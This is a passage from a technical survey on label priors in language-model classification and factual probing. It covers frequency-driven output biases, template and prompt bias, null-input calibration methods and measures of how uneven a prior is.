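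When a masked language model is used for classification, the correct prior becomes the frequency of each class rather than of its label word. In a balanced test of four news topics, a quarter of the stories are about sport, however often the word "Sports" occurs in Wikipedia. Accuracy on a balanced test is one minus the balanced error, so the formula above gives the right correction, provided that $P(y)$ is the prior the model applies to the label words. Corpus counts are a poor substitute for that prior. In Guo and Yuan's tests of newer models, the model favoured the more frequent label word in only 7 of 14 cases.

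### Larger models and models without these constants

The table suggests that $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is only one place where a model can store word frequencies. In GPT-2 XL, $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ still points along the frequency direction, with a correlation of 0.70, but removing it hardly changes the average prediction. Something else in the network must therefore keep that average close to the word frequencies in the corpus.

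Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, give a general reason. Let $\bar h$ be the average of the final states that the model multiplies by the output embeddings, with $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ already included. If a word's probability doesn't vary too much between contexts, then approximately

$$\log(\text{average probability of } v) \approx \bar h \cdot w_v + \text{constant}$$

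A model with no bias parameters can still favour common words if its hidden states have a non-zero average that points towards those words' embeddings. In a regression, the output embeddings explained 83% of the variation in log average probability for both BERT base and BERT large, though Cho and colleagues call their BERT figures rough. They also tested the relationship causally in left-to-right models, where editing a word's embedding along the direction they had found could make the word up to 20 times more or less likely with little effect on other words. The embeddings came to encode corpus frequencies very early in training, before the model's parameters had visibly begun to converge.

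Stolfo and colleagues identified "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia 410M, GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. These neurons raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to its log frequency. When active, one of them suppresses common words and brings the predictions closer to the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues take this to mean that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than their frequency justifies.

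*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies "outlier dimensions", the few entries in the final state that take extreme values for most inputs, in eight larger left-to-right models. In Llama 3 8B, setting 12 of them to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and raised the number of different words the model predicted from 8,034 to 12,030. When only those 12 were kept, the model predicted only 150 different words, mainly "in", "and" and punctuation. Three of the eight models deviated from this pattern. The Llama result is useful here because Llama models have no $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$.

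ModernBERT keeps only $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ of the three lists. Warner and colleagues kept it because they thought it might offset some of the harm from using the same embeddings for input and output. ModernBERT therefore lacks BERT's main store of word frequency, but training still pushes it to match word frequencies. Because $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ remains, the condition on average probabilities still applies, and ModernBERT can meet it through $b_{\mathrm{last}}$, the average state or both. Its design is no reason to expect even label priors.

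### RoBERTa, capitals and word pieces

Kobayashi and colleagues did not test RoBERTa, the model used in most of the classification results, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The evidence on RoBERTa comes from studies that had other aims.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two outlier dimensions in each of BERT base and RoBERTa base. The hidden values in these dimensions correlated with how often the encoded token occurred in the pre-training text. When the researchers switched the dimensions off by setting 48 parameters in each model's normalisation layers to zero, BERT filled blanks with common words more often and rare words less often, and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

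Macocco and colleagues found the opposite, which they suggest may be because the studies used different kinds of model and defined outliers differently. Another possible explanation is that the change damaged the model. The same change cut BERT's accuracy on a sentence-pair task from 84.5% to 58.4%, and a model that can no longer use the context well would fall back on word frequency, as Pythia does when it is uncertain. Either way, frequency affects RoBERTa's predictions through more than the constants in its prediction layer.

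RoBERTa's embeddings also reflect frequency. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, plotted the token embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa base in two dimensions and found that common tokens cluster together while rare ones are scattered. The average cosine similarity between RoBERTa's embeddings was only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for cased BERT. RoBERTa may therefore lack a strong shared direction like BERT's, even though its embeddings are still arranged partly by frequency. When Jiang and colleagues represented sentences by averaging their token embeddings, leaving out the most common tokens raised RoBERTa's rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.56 to 0.65. Some of that gain is probably not due to frequency itself, because the most common tokens are words like "the" that contribute little to a sentence's meaning.

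The same plots place lowercase tokens that begin a word, capitalised tokens that begin a word, and pieces from inside words in three different regions. "Sports" and "sports" are different tokens with different embeddings, so changing only the capital letter in a verbalizer can change the label prior. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly throughout training, may add to the disadvantage of rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Pinto and colleagues in which weight decay disproportionately eroded low-frequency tokens, and the overall training loss did not reveal it.

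How the tokenizer splits a word also matters. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compares strings that barely made it into a model's vocabulary as single tokens with strings that narrowly missed and must be split. The single tokens received significantly more probability, and the gap grew during training. Most of the experiments used small English models, so the size of the effect in RoBERTa is unknown. If it carries over, a label word that is split would tend to score lower than a single-token label word of the same frequency, and averaging the scores of the pieces, as Hu and colleagues do, would not necessarily correct this.

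## What the template and the topic words add

The constants in the prediction layer give a word the same advantage in every prompt. The template adds another advantage by changing the state at the blank. Let $h(T)$ be the state at the blank, before the layer adds $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, when template $T$ contains an uninformative text. The offset between two label words is $h(T)\cdot(w_{v_1}-w_{v_2})$ plus the fixed terms from $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{last}}$.

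A label prior therefore depends on the model, the template and the set of label words. The claim that RoBERTa prefers "Technology" has a definite meaning only for a given template and set of competing words.

The wording of a template can change a model's prior substantially. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, collected 100 templates for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. They replaced the subject of each sentence with "N/A", a question mark or nothing, and recorded the probabilities at the blank. For the relation that says what kind of thing the subject is, "science" had an average probability of 8.30% over all the templates, but 52.79% in "[MASK] contains X as one of its elements", where X marks the subject. Accuracy also varied with the wording. A large BERT scored 13.6% on average and 45.0% with the best template for each relation,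 although the second figure is inflated because the researchers picked those templates using the test facts themselves.

Most of the evidence on templates comes from fact retrieval of this kind, where the subject of a fact is easy to remove, leaving only the template in the prompt.

### The same relations with different answers

LAMA breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. Each relation has one template, so every birthplace question has the same form as "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]." A few answers are correct for a large share of the questions. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, to measure how much this imbalance matters.

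WIKI-UNI covers the same 41 relations. For each one, Cao and colleagues sampled 50,000 facts from the database Wikidata, kept those whose answer was in the model's vocabulary, and grouped them by answer. They cut every group larger than the median down to the median size and deleted the smaller groups. Within a relation, every remaining answer is equally common. A model that works from the subject should spread its predictions much more widely on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. BERT-large did not:

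| | Share of facts with the most common answer | Share with the five most common | BERT-large precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, correct answers | 22.04% | 48.03% | – |
| LAMA, BERT-large's predictions | 31.09% | 57.93% | 30.36% |
| WIKI-UNI, correct answers | 1.68% | 7.78% | – |
| WIKI-UNI, BERT-large's predictions | 27.12% | 52.18% | 16.47% |

The five most frequent predictions covered over half of WIKI-UNI, where the five most frequent answers covered less than 8%. In more than half of the relations, the prediction distributions on the two sets had a correlation above 0.8. RoBERTa-large behaved similarly. Its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%, and its top five predictions covered 63.58% of WIKI-UNI.

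Some of the drop in precision may also occur because the two sets contain different facts, and evening out the answers probably brings in more obscure subjects. This would not explain why the predictions stay so concentrated.

### Predictions with no subject

Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, with prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK].", and recorded the probabilities at the second blank, which depend only on the template and the model. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of the model's predictions when it saw the subjects. Cao and colleagues call the process "guided guessing", in which the template mostly determines the answer and the subject adjusts it.

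That description is a little too strong. The correlation compares totals over a whole relation, so it doesn't measure how often the subject changes an individual answer. BERT-large also scores 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, about ten times the 1.68% that the best constant answer would score, so the subject clearly contributes.

Some evidence about individual answers comes from GPT-2 XL. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) adds noise to the embeddings of the subject and measures how much the probability of the original prediction changes. The noise had less effect when the template already favoured the prediction, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Sometimes the noise raised the probability. One such template was "In X, the language spoken is a mixture of", which GPT-2 XL tended to complete with "English" or "German".

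*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "prompt bias" for the preference that remains when a prompt has no subject. Its experiments are closer to text classification, because the model is limited to a fixed list of candidates of the right type, much as a classifier chooses among label words. When [MASK] replaced the subject in the template "X is affiliated with the [MASK] religion.", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also predicted "Christian" for Albanians, where the correct answer in LAMA is "Muslim".

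To compare templates, they measured the distance between the subject-free probabilities $P$ and an even distribution $U$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+U)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The measure is zero when $P$ is uniform and, unlike KL alone, it is bounded. On average over the 41 relations, every model showed a clear bias with every kind of prompt. BERT-large was more biased than BERT-base, especially with ordinary wording. RoBERTa-large's bias stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 across prompt types.

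These values don't carry over to a task with a handful of classes, because the divergence depends on the number of candidates, and facts about birthplaces or employers have many. With natural logarithms, a prior that puts all its probability on one label has a divergence of 0.38 with four labels and 0.67 with 100.

### Prompts tuned to the answers

People who write prompts look for the ones that score best, and several methods automate the search. LPAQA finds templates by text mining and paraphrasing. AutoPrompt searches for a string of tokens, often unreadable, that makes the correct answers more likely on a set of training facts. OptiPrompt replaces the words with a few input vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent. All three methods keep the model's parameters fixed.

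Cao and colleagues found that higher-scoring prompts made subject-free predictions whose distribution was closer to that of LAMA's answers. From hand-written to mined to AutoPrompt templates, precision rose from 30.36% to 39.49% to 40.36%, and the KL divergence between the two distributions fell from 12.27 to 10.40 to 10.27. Some of the higher-scoring templates don't express the relation being tested. For the city where someone worked, "X was born in Y" scored 40.25% and "X used to work in Y" only 11.01%.

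Some gains of this kind don't come from a lucky prior. For citizenship, "X is Y citizen" scored 0% and "X returned to Y" scored 43.58%. The first template calls for an adjective such as "Danish", but only the country's name counts as correct in LAMA. When Cao and colleagues added ten example facts before the hand-written citizenship template, precision rose by 43 points, almost entirely from getting the type of answer right. Across all relations, the ten examples raised the average from 30.36% to 36.23% but hardly changed how the correct answer ranked among candidates of the same type. Classification with a fixed list of label words rules out type errors, so the template's effect on the prior matters more there.

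Xu and colleagues measured how accurate BERT-base would be using its prior alone. For each template, they took the answer the model favoured without a subject and gave it for every fact. On LAMA, this scored 5.23% with hand-written templates, 13.52% with AutoPrompt and 16.47% with OptiPrompt. On WIKI-UNI, it scored at most 1.72% with any kind of prompt. Tuning the prompts had therefore moved the prior towards LAMA's common answers. The prior explains much less of the accuracy with hand-written templates, since BERT-base scored 37.1% with them when it saw the subjects.

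The shift comes from the tuning data. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt learn from 800 Wikidata facts per relation that don't appear in LAMA but have similar answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt and found that always giving the most common answer in these data scores 17.3% on LAMA. A word-counting classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6% without a language model. AutoPrompt's template for the relation "position held" made BERT answer "bishop" for every fact in the test.

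Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one of three models trained only on the tuning data could predict, and 23,493 hard ones:

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over hand-written templates on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones, so it also seems to retrieve more facts from BERT itself. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the split is imperfect, because a better classifier might also predict some of the hard facts from the tuning data.

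Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied the same effect in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, calling it "object bias" (the object is the answer in a fact). They removed the subject from each prompt, took the ten highest-scoring answers and computed the entropy of their probabilities, which is about 2.305 when all ten are equal. The entropy was 2.077 for hand-written templates and 1.754 for P-tuning, which like OptiPrompt adjusts input vectors. The correlation between the correct answer's rank with the subject and its rank without it was 0.26 for hand-written templates and 0.43 for P-tuning. For P-tuning, it rose to 0.48 among the facts that the model got wrong, so a biased prior was probably responsible for some of those errors.

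The simplest remedy tested was to discard training facts with the two most common answers until neither outnumbered the third. This raised P-tuning's entropy to 1.924 but lowered its accuracy on LAMA from 49.4% to 48.8%. A second remedy kept all the data and added two terms to the training loss, one that evens out the subject-free scores and one that pushes the state at the blank away from the favoured answers. With BERT-base, entropy rose to 2.141 and accuracy to 50.4%. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.8%. Evening out the prior during tuning need not lower accuracy, even on a skewed test, because the prompt can still learn from the subjects which answers are likely.

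Few-shot classification carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Someone who tries ten templates on a small labelled sample and keeps the best may be choosing the one whose offset happens to suit that sample.

### Subtracting the subject-free state

Xu and colleagues remove the template's contribution without any training. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, such as "Albanians is affiliated with the [MASK] religion.", and keep the state at the blank just before the output embeddings.
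2. Run it again with [MASK] in place of "Albanians" and keep the state at the same blank.
3. Subtract the second state from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by the output embeddings as usual, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

The subtraction has to come at this point in the network because everything after it is linear. Both states already include $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, so it cancels, and BERT's main store of word frequency disappears along with the effect of the template. If the output layer still adds $b_{\mathrm{last}}$, the corrected score is

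$$\tilde z_v = (h(x) - h(T))\cdot w_v + b_{\mathrm{last},v} = z_v(x) - z_v(T) + b_{\mathrm{last},v}$$

where $z_v(T)$ is the logit of word $v$ without a subject. Suppose that "Christian" scores 9 and "Muslim" 8 for Albanians, that they score 7 and 3 without a subject, and that their entries in $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ are equal (all invented). The differences are 2 and 5, so the answer changes to "Muslim".

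For choosing a label, Xu and colleagues' method is almost the same as the earlier methods they contrast it with, which adjust output probabilities. Subtracting the subject-free logits ranks the candidates exactly as dividing their probabilities by the subject-free probabilities would, so the only difference in ranking comes from $b_{\mathrm{last}}$. Working on the state has the practical advantage of producing a corrected vector, which other applications such as sentence embeddings could use.

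The table gives BERT-base's accuracy before and after the subtraction.

| Prompt | LAMA before | LAMA after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| LPAQA | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Subtracting the offsets raised accuracy on the balanced set, WIKI-UNI, and lowered it on the skewed one, LAMA, as the arithmetic predicts. RoBERTa-large gained 3.5 to 4.6 points on WIKI-UNI and lost 5.7 to 16.2 on LAMA. The tuned prompts lost the most on LAMA, and all four kinds of prompt then scored within about three points of each other there. With hand-written templates, Llama 2 7B, a larger left-to-right model, gained 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI and lost 3.5 on LAMA.

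Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as the removal of undeserved points. They found that up to about 90% of the newly wrong answers were on facts whose correct answer the template favoured. They also retested after deleting the facts whose answers were among the $k$ most favoured. As $k$ grew to 32, the effect of the subtraction on LAMA changed from a loss to a gain of up to 10.8 points. This second test is weaker than it looks, because it removes exactly the cases in which the prior helps. Almost any correction that lowers the favoured answers would look good on the remaining cases, where the prior hurts.

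The subtraction can also remove too much. With RoBERTa-large and AutoPrompt, accuracy on LAMA fell from 42.3% to 26.1%, below the 30.7% that hand-written templates reached after the same correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the subject may not be the best way to estimate the bias, and a different filler in its place would change the state that is subtracted.

### Words inside the prompt that pull towards a label

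In some tasks, part of the template changes with the text. Aspect-level sentiment analysis asks for the opinion about one particular aspect. For the review "Wonderful food but poor service.", He and colleagues add "Service was [MASK]." and compare the scores of "terrible", "okay" and "great". For a review of the dessert, the prompt becomes "Dessert was [MASK]." The prior can change with the noun, an effect called association bias. If people write about service mostly to complain, pre-training may lead the model to score "terrible" highest in the service prompt even without a review.

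The effect is easiest to see in sentences that express no opinion. *Aspect Is Not You Need* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which He and colleagues cite for association bias, gives the example "Desserts include flan and sopaipillas". The correct label for "desserts" is neutral, but a BERT classifier tends to choose positive. The paper attributes this to the pleasant words that surround "desserts" in the pre-training text. *Eliminating Sentiment Bias for Aspect-Level Sentiment Classification with Unsupervised Opinion Extraction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar error on "music" in "There's candlelight and music". It also reports that more than 65% of the neutral aspects in standard test sets have no opinion word, so the text gives the model little evidence and the label depends on the prior.

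Both examples come from classifiers with a trained output layer, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model predicts label words at a blank. He and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their three aspect-level datasets share the template and the label words but differ in the aspects that fill the first slot. When they corrected RoBERTa's prior using one dataset's aspect words, performance improved more on that dataset than on the other two.

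A single offset can't remove association bias. In an aspect-level task, though, the word that causes the bias is often in the template, so each aspect word can have its own offset. Running the model on "An empty sentence. Service was [MASK]." estimates the offset for "service", and a second run with "dessert" estimates the offset for that word. This method doesn't work for a biasing word in the body of a review, because removing the rest of the review to isolate the word would also remove the context that gives it its meaning.

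### When an association is knowledge

Some of these associations are true. BERT tends to predict that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome, and it is right more often than it would be without using the names. This prediction may be the best available answer about a stranger, but it should earn no credit in a test of which facts BERT has stored about particular people. Cao and colleagues conclude that masked language models are not reliable stores of facts, whereas Xu and colleagues think they could be once the prior is removed. Neither conclusion implies that an even prior is right for every use.

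For classification, the test is whether the association holds among the texts to be classified. Let $a$ be the aspect, $p$ the model's probabilities and $q$ the true ones. If the model reads the rest of the text correctly, the right adjustment is

$$q(y \mid x, a) \propto \frac{q(y \mid a)}{p(y \mid a)}\; p(y \mid x, a)$$

This is the earlier correction for class frequencies, with separate frequencies for each aspect. Suppose that, without a review, the model gives "terrible" three times the probability of "great" for "service", and that complaints about service outnumber praise by 2 to 1 in the reviews being classified. The right correction divides the odds of "terrible" by 3 and multiplies them by 2. Removing the association entirely only divides by 3, so the odds of a complaint are half what they should be.

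In practice, $q(y \mid a)$ is rarely known. A dataset of reviews mentions hundreds of different aspects, many of them once or twice, and estimating a complaint rate for each would take far more labels than a few-shot task provides. An even prior is therefore a convenient default, and it matters most for texts that give little evidence either way. Outside knowledge is a doubtful substitute for those estimates. Wang, Shen and colleagues took the sentiment of each aspect from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive, negative or neutral, but *Aspect Is Not You Need* argues that nobody knows whether the dictionary's ratings match the bias in the model.

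*Aspect Is Not You Need* instead hides the aspect from the classifier, on the grounds that a person can tell that "I had a delicious ___" is positive without knowing what was eaten. A BERT classifier trained with a neutral marker in place of the aspect scored 87.0% on restaurant reviews with the aspect hidden and 87.5% with it visible, so the word added little there.

That argument fails when the aspect determines what the opinion word means. "Long" is praise for a laptop's battery life but a complaint about the wait for a table, and a classifier that isn't given the aspect can't distinguish the two. Subtracting an offset for each aspect is a milder correction, because it removes the bias toward "great" that "battery life" introduces but still lets the model treat "long" differently for a battery and a wait.

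## Measuring the preference with inputs that say nothing

Correcting a label prior requires an estimate of it for the model and template in use. Zhao and colleagues estimated GPT-3's prior by replacing the review with "N/A" in a sentiment prompt with two demonstrations. Because "N/A" has no sentiment, an unbiased classifier would assign 50% each to "Positive" and "Negative", but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive". The same method works on a masked language model.

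### One measurement, step by step

He and colleagues probe RoBERTa with null inputs, texts meant to carry no information about the class. For AG News, the measurement goes like this:

1. Collect some null inputs, such as "An empty sentence."
2. Put each one into the task's template, which gives "An empty sentence. It is about [MASK]."
3. Run the model and compute the probabilities of the four label words, as for a real headline.
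4. Average the probabilities over the null inputs.
5. Compare the average with equal probabilities, here 25% each.

With three null inputs, the results might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Null input | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An empty sentence." | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| "N/A" | 5% | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| "A message without purpose." | 15% | 10% | 15% | 60% |
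| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

The measurement needs no labelled data and doesn't change the model. If the task's prompts contain demonstrations, the null prompts should contain them too, because demonstrations also shift the prior.

Step 4 could average either probabilities or log-odds. Averaging the probabilities gives log-odds of log 7 = 1.95 for "Technology" over "Sports", whereas averaging the three separate log-odds gives 2.03. The gap grows when predictions vary more across the null inputs. Most studies average probabilities, but averaging log-odds is the natural choice for an offset, since the offset is itself a log-odds.

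The comparison in step 5 assumes, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* states, that a content-free input should ideally get equal label probabilities. This assumption suits classification with balanced classes but not word prediction, where a good model's predictions for an uninformative blank follow word frequency.

### Choosing a null input

Any text has some content, and each kind of null input misses something.

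| In place of the text | What the estimate captures | What it misses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (empty string) | Word frequency and the template's wording | Any effect of having a text before the template |
| "N/A" | The same, with a short text present | Adds the associations of "N/A" itself |
| [MASK] | The same, with a marker familiar from pre-training | Represents one hidden token, unlike a whole review or article |
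| Random English words | The effect of a text's length | Grammar and the task's subject matter |
| Random words from the task's texts | The vocabulary of the domain as well | Word order; adds class evidence if the texts are unbalanced |
| Many generated sentences | Ordinary grammar, with the quirks of single sentences averaged out | The domain, and often the length |
| Unlabelled real texts, averaged | Everything typical of the task's texts | Adds the true class frequencies |

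Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. They chose this mixture because it worked best on AG News, then used it for every other dataset. GPT-3 has no mask token, so it processed "[MASK]" as ordinary text, whereas BERT treats it as a second blank to fill. RoBERTa spells its mask token differently, so "[MASK]" in a RoBERTa prompt would be ordinary text alongside the real blank.

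He and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "null meaning symbols, words, phrases, and sentences", 500 at a time, and removed duplicates until they had 1,000. Using many inputs reduces the effect of any odd one on the average. Some were strings such as "123abc" and rows of punctuation. He and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa saw few such strings in pre-training and represents them erratically, so they filtered many of them out.

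A null input can also be evidence for a class. If the labels are "neutral" and "hate", the correct label for "N/A" is "neutral", since an empty tweet isn't hateful. A high probability for "neutral" may then show that the model understands the task, and correcting for it as if it were a bias would push real tweets towards "hate". The label "okay" raises the same problem in sentiment tasks. He and colleagues argue that null information differs from neutral sentiment, and show that a sentiment model represents their null inputs differently from neutral movie reviews. This is weak evidence, because the model would probably represent sentences about emptiness and sentences about films differently just because their subjects differ.

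### Three kinds of label bias

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou et al., 2023) divides label preferences by source. *Vanilla-label bias* is a preference for a label word itself, for example because it is common. *Context-label bias* comes from the prompt around the text, including the template and the choice and order of demonstrations. *Domain-label bias* comes from the vocabulary of the texts to be classified. In the paper's example, a model must decide whether a patient is "sick" or "healthy". Most medical writing is about people with health problems, so ordinary medical vocabulary is associated with "sick" and biases the model toward that label for every patient.

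They detected domain-label bias by comparing two kinds of random text. One consisted of random English words and the other of words drawn at random from the task's own texts. On a set of tweets, GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" after random English words. After random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" 95%. They define the bias as the distance between the two sets of label probabilities:

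$$\text{domain-label bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left\lvert P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}) \right\rvert$$

For the tweets, this is about 0.45. The formula measures only the shift that the domain's vocabulary causes. A model that gave "hate" a probability of 95% after both kinds of text would score zero despite its strong preference.

Across 24 datasets, the shift was largest for detecting hate speech, irony and offensive language, and smallest for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was small for movie reviews and larger for financial statements and poems. On the datasets with the largest shift, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, regardless of which demonstrations the prompt contained.

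#### The trouble with "N/A"

Fei and colleagues also tested "N/A" as a null input. On three sentiment datasets, they divided GPT-J's label probabilities by those it gave for "N/A", which should have removed its preference. Instead, the predictions shifted further towards "positive". Dividing by a prior raises "positive" only if the prior favours "negative", so GPT-J must have favoured "negative" when given "N/A". Repeating "N/A" several times made the effect stronger, but the same number of random English words did not have this effect. The direction may depend on the model and the prompt, since GPT-3 favoured "Positive" for "N/A" in Zhao and colleagues' example.

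#### The domain-context estimate

Their alternative starts from unlabelled texts of the task. It pools all their words, draws $L$ of them at random, where $L$ is the average length of a text, and puts the resulting string $r_j$ into the prompt. The estimate is the average over $M$ such strings:

$$\bar{P}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, T)$$

The classifier then chooses the label with the highest $P(y \mid x, T)/\bar{P}(y)$. If the prompt contains demonstrations, both probabilities are computed with them included. Twenty random strings gave a stable estimate, and 50 unlabelled texts supplied enough words. Long texts were classified better with long random strings, and short texts with short ones.

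With eight demonstrations, GPT-J's macro-F1 averaged 48.9 over the 24 datasets. Correcting with a placeholder such as "N/A" raised it to 50.1, and the domain-context estimate raised it to 59.1. On the hate-speech tweets, the corresponding scores were 32.8, 36.4 and 61.2.

Changing the label words can also remove domain-label bias. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y", calibrating with English words and with domain words gave nearly the same result. But the original labels still gave the highest scores after the domain-context correction, so a strong measured preference is a poor reason to abandon label words that describe the classes well.

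If the classes are uneven, the estimate from shuffled text includes some genuine evidence, as an average over real texts does. Shuffling also destroys negation and irony. For example, a tweet that quotes a slur to condemn it adds the slur to the pool but not the condemnation.

### What carries over to masked language models

Fei and colleagues ran one experiment on a masked model, zero-shot classification with RoBERTa-large on the same 24 datasets. Macro-F1 averaged 37.5 without correction, 38.1 with the placeholder estimate and 48.8 with the domain-context estimate. The placeholder lowered the score on 13 datasets, while the domain words raised it on 23 and left it unchanged on one. Domain words therefore work better than placeholders for RoBERTa as well, at least without demonstrations.

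Other findings are less certain to hold for masked models. Fei and colleagues did not test "N/A" separately on RoBERTa. The placeholder correction lowered RoBERTa's scores by 1 to 3 points on all three two-way review datasets. This fits the result for GPT-J but doesn't show which label "N/A" favours. Vanilla-label bias should exist in any model that learns word frequencies, and BERT's prediction layer contains a clear source of it. Context-label bias may differ more because it partly reflects reading order. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tends to repeat labels that appear near the end of its prompt. A masked model reads both sides of the blank, and its demonstrations follow the text, so the same pattern may not appear.

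### Real texts as the reference

Averaging the model's predictions over real texts avoids artificial inputs, but the average also depends on how common each class is in those texts. Labelled texts make this easy to correct. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) averages the predictions for each true class separately and then averages the results, so every class counts equally. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) draws equal numbers of questions from each class and averages the log-probabilities of the answers. About 100 questions gave stable results.

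Reasonable methods of measuring a prior can disagree. Guo and Yuan measured the log-odds of label pairs in five newer models, once with only the answer slot in the prompt and once with real texts before the slot but no demonstrations. Over 82 combinations of model and label pair, the two measurements favoured the same word in 73% of cases and had a correlation of 0.68.

They also tried null inputs on the 45 cases of label collapse, all with eight demonstrations in the prompt. Subtracting the average over the test texts had balanced the predicted labels in every case, but estimates from placeholder strings, random domain words and null sentences each did so in only 16. In the 38 most extreme cases, the estimate from placeholder strings always had the right sign but was often too small. It never restored balance when it was below 55% of the average log-odds on real texts, and restored it in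 four of the five cases where it reached 80%.

More classes make the problem worse. With four label words on AG News, the placeholder estimate restored balance in only 49 of 894 cases, compared with 824 for the average over test texts. Bhatt and Ivanova also found that correcting with null inputs made Llama 3.1 8B's answers to four-option questions more uneven. *Batch Calibration*, which uses the average over test texts, criticises null inputs on similar grounds. Much of this evidence concerns prompts with demonstrations. A null input may be better for measuring pre-training bias alone, which is what He and colleagues use it for.

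### Turning a prior into one number

Comparing models or tasks usually requires a single number for how uneven a prior is. Let $P$ be the prior over $K$ labels, with probabilities $p_y$, and let $U$ be the even distribution, which gives each label $1/K$. The table gives the common measures for the prior from the invented example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Maximum for $K$ labels | Value ÷ maximum |
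|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert U)$ | $\sum_y p_y \log(K p_y)$ | 0.446 | $\log K$ = 1.386 | 0.32 |
| Reversed KL, $\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert P)$ | $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \log(K p_y)$ | 0.430 | None | – |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert M) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert M)$, with $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+U)$ | 0.105 | 0.380 for $K=4$ | 0.28 |
| Population variance | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y (p_y - \frac{1}{K})^2$ | 0.0675 | $(K-1)/K^2$ = 0.1875 | 0.36 |
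| Total variation distance | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \lvert p_y - \frac{1}{K} \rvert$ | 0.45 | $1 - 1/K$ = 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_y p_y \log p_y$ | 0.940 | $\log K$ = 1.386 | 0.68 |
| Log-odds of the top label against another | $\log(p_1/p_2)$ | 1.946 | None | – |

Unlike the other measures, entropy is highest when the prior is even. It equals $\log K - \mathrm{KL}(P \Vert U)$, so either quantity can be computed from the other. He et al. use the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert P)$, as a training loss and report the variance of the prior before and after training.

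The maximum variance follows from rewriting the formula as $\frac{1}{K}\sum_y p_y^2 - \frac{1}{K^2}$. No probability exceeds 1, so $p_y^2 \le p_y$ and the sum of squares is at most 1. It equals 1 only when one label has all the probability. The maximum is therefore $\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{K^2} = (K-1)/K^2$. The maxima of the other bounded measures also change with the number of labels:

| Labels | $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert U)$ | Jensen–Shannon | Population variance | Total variation |
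|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.380 | 0.188 | 0.750 |
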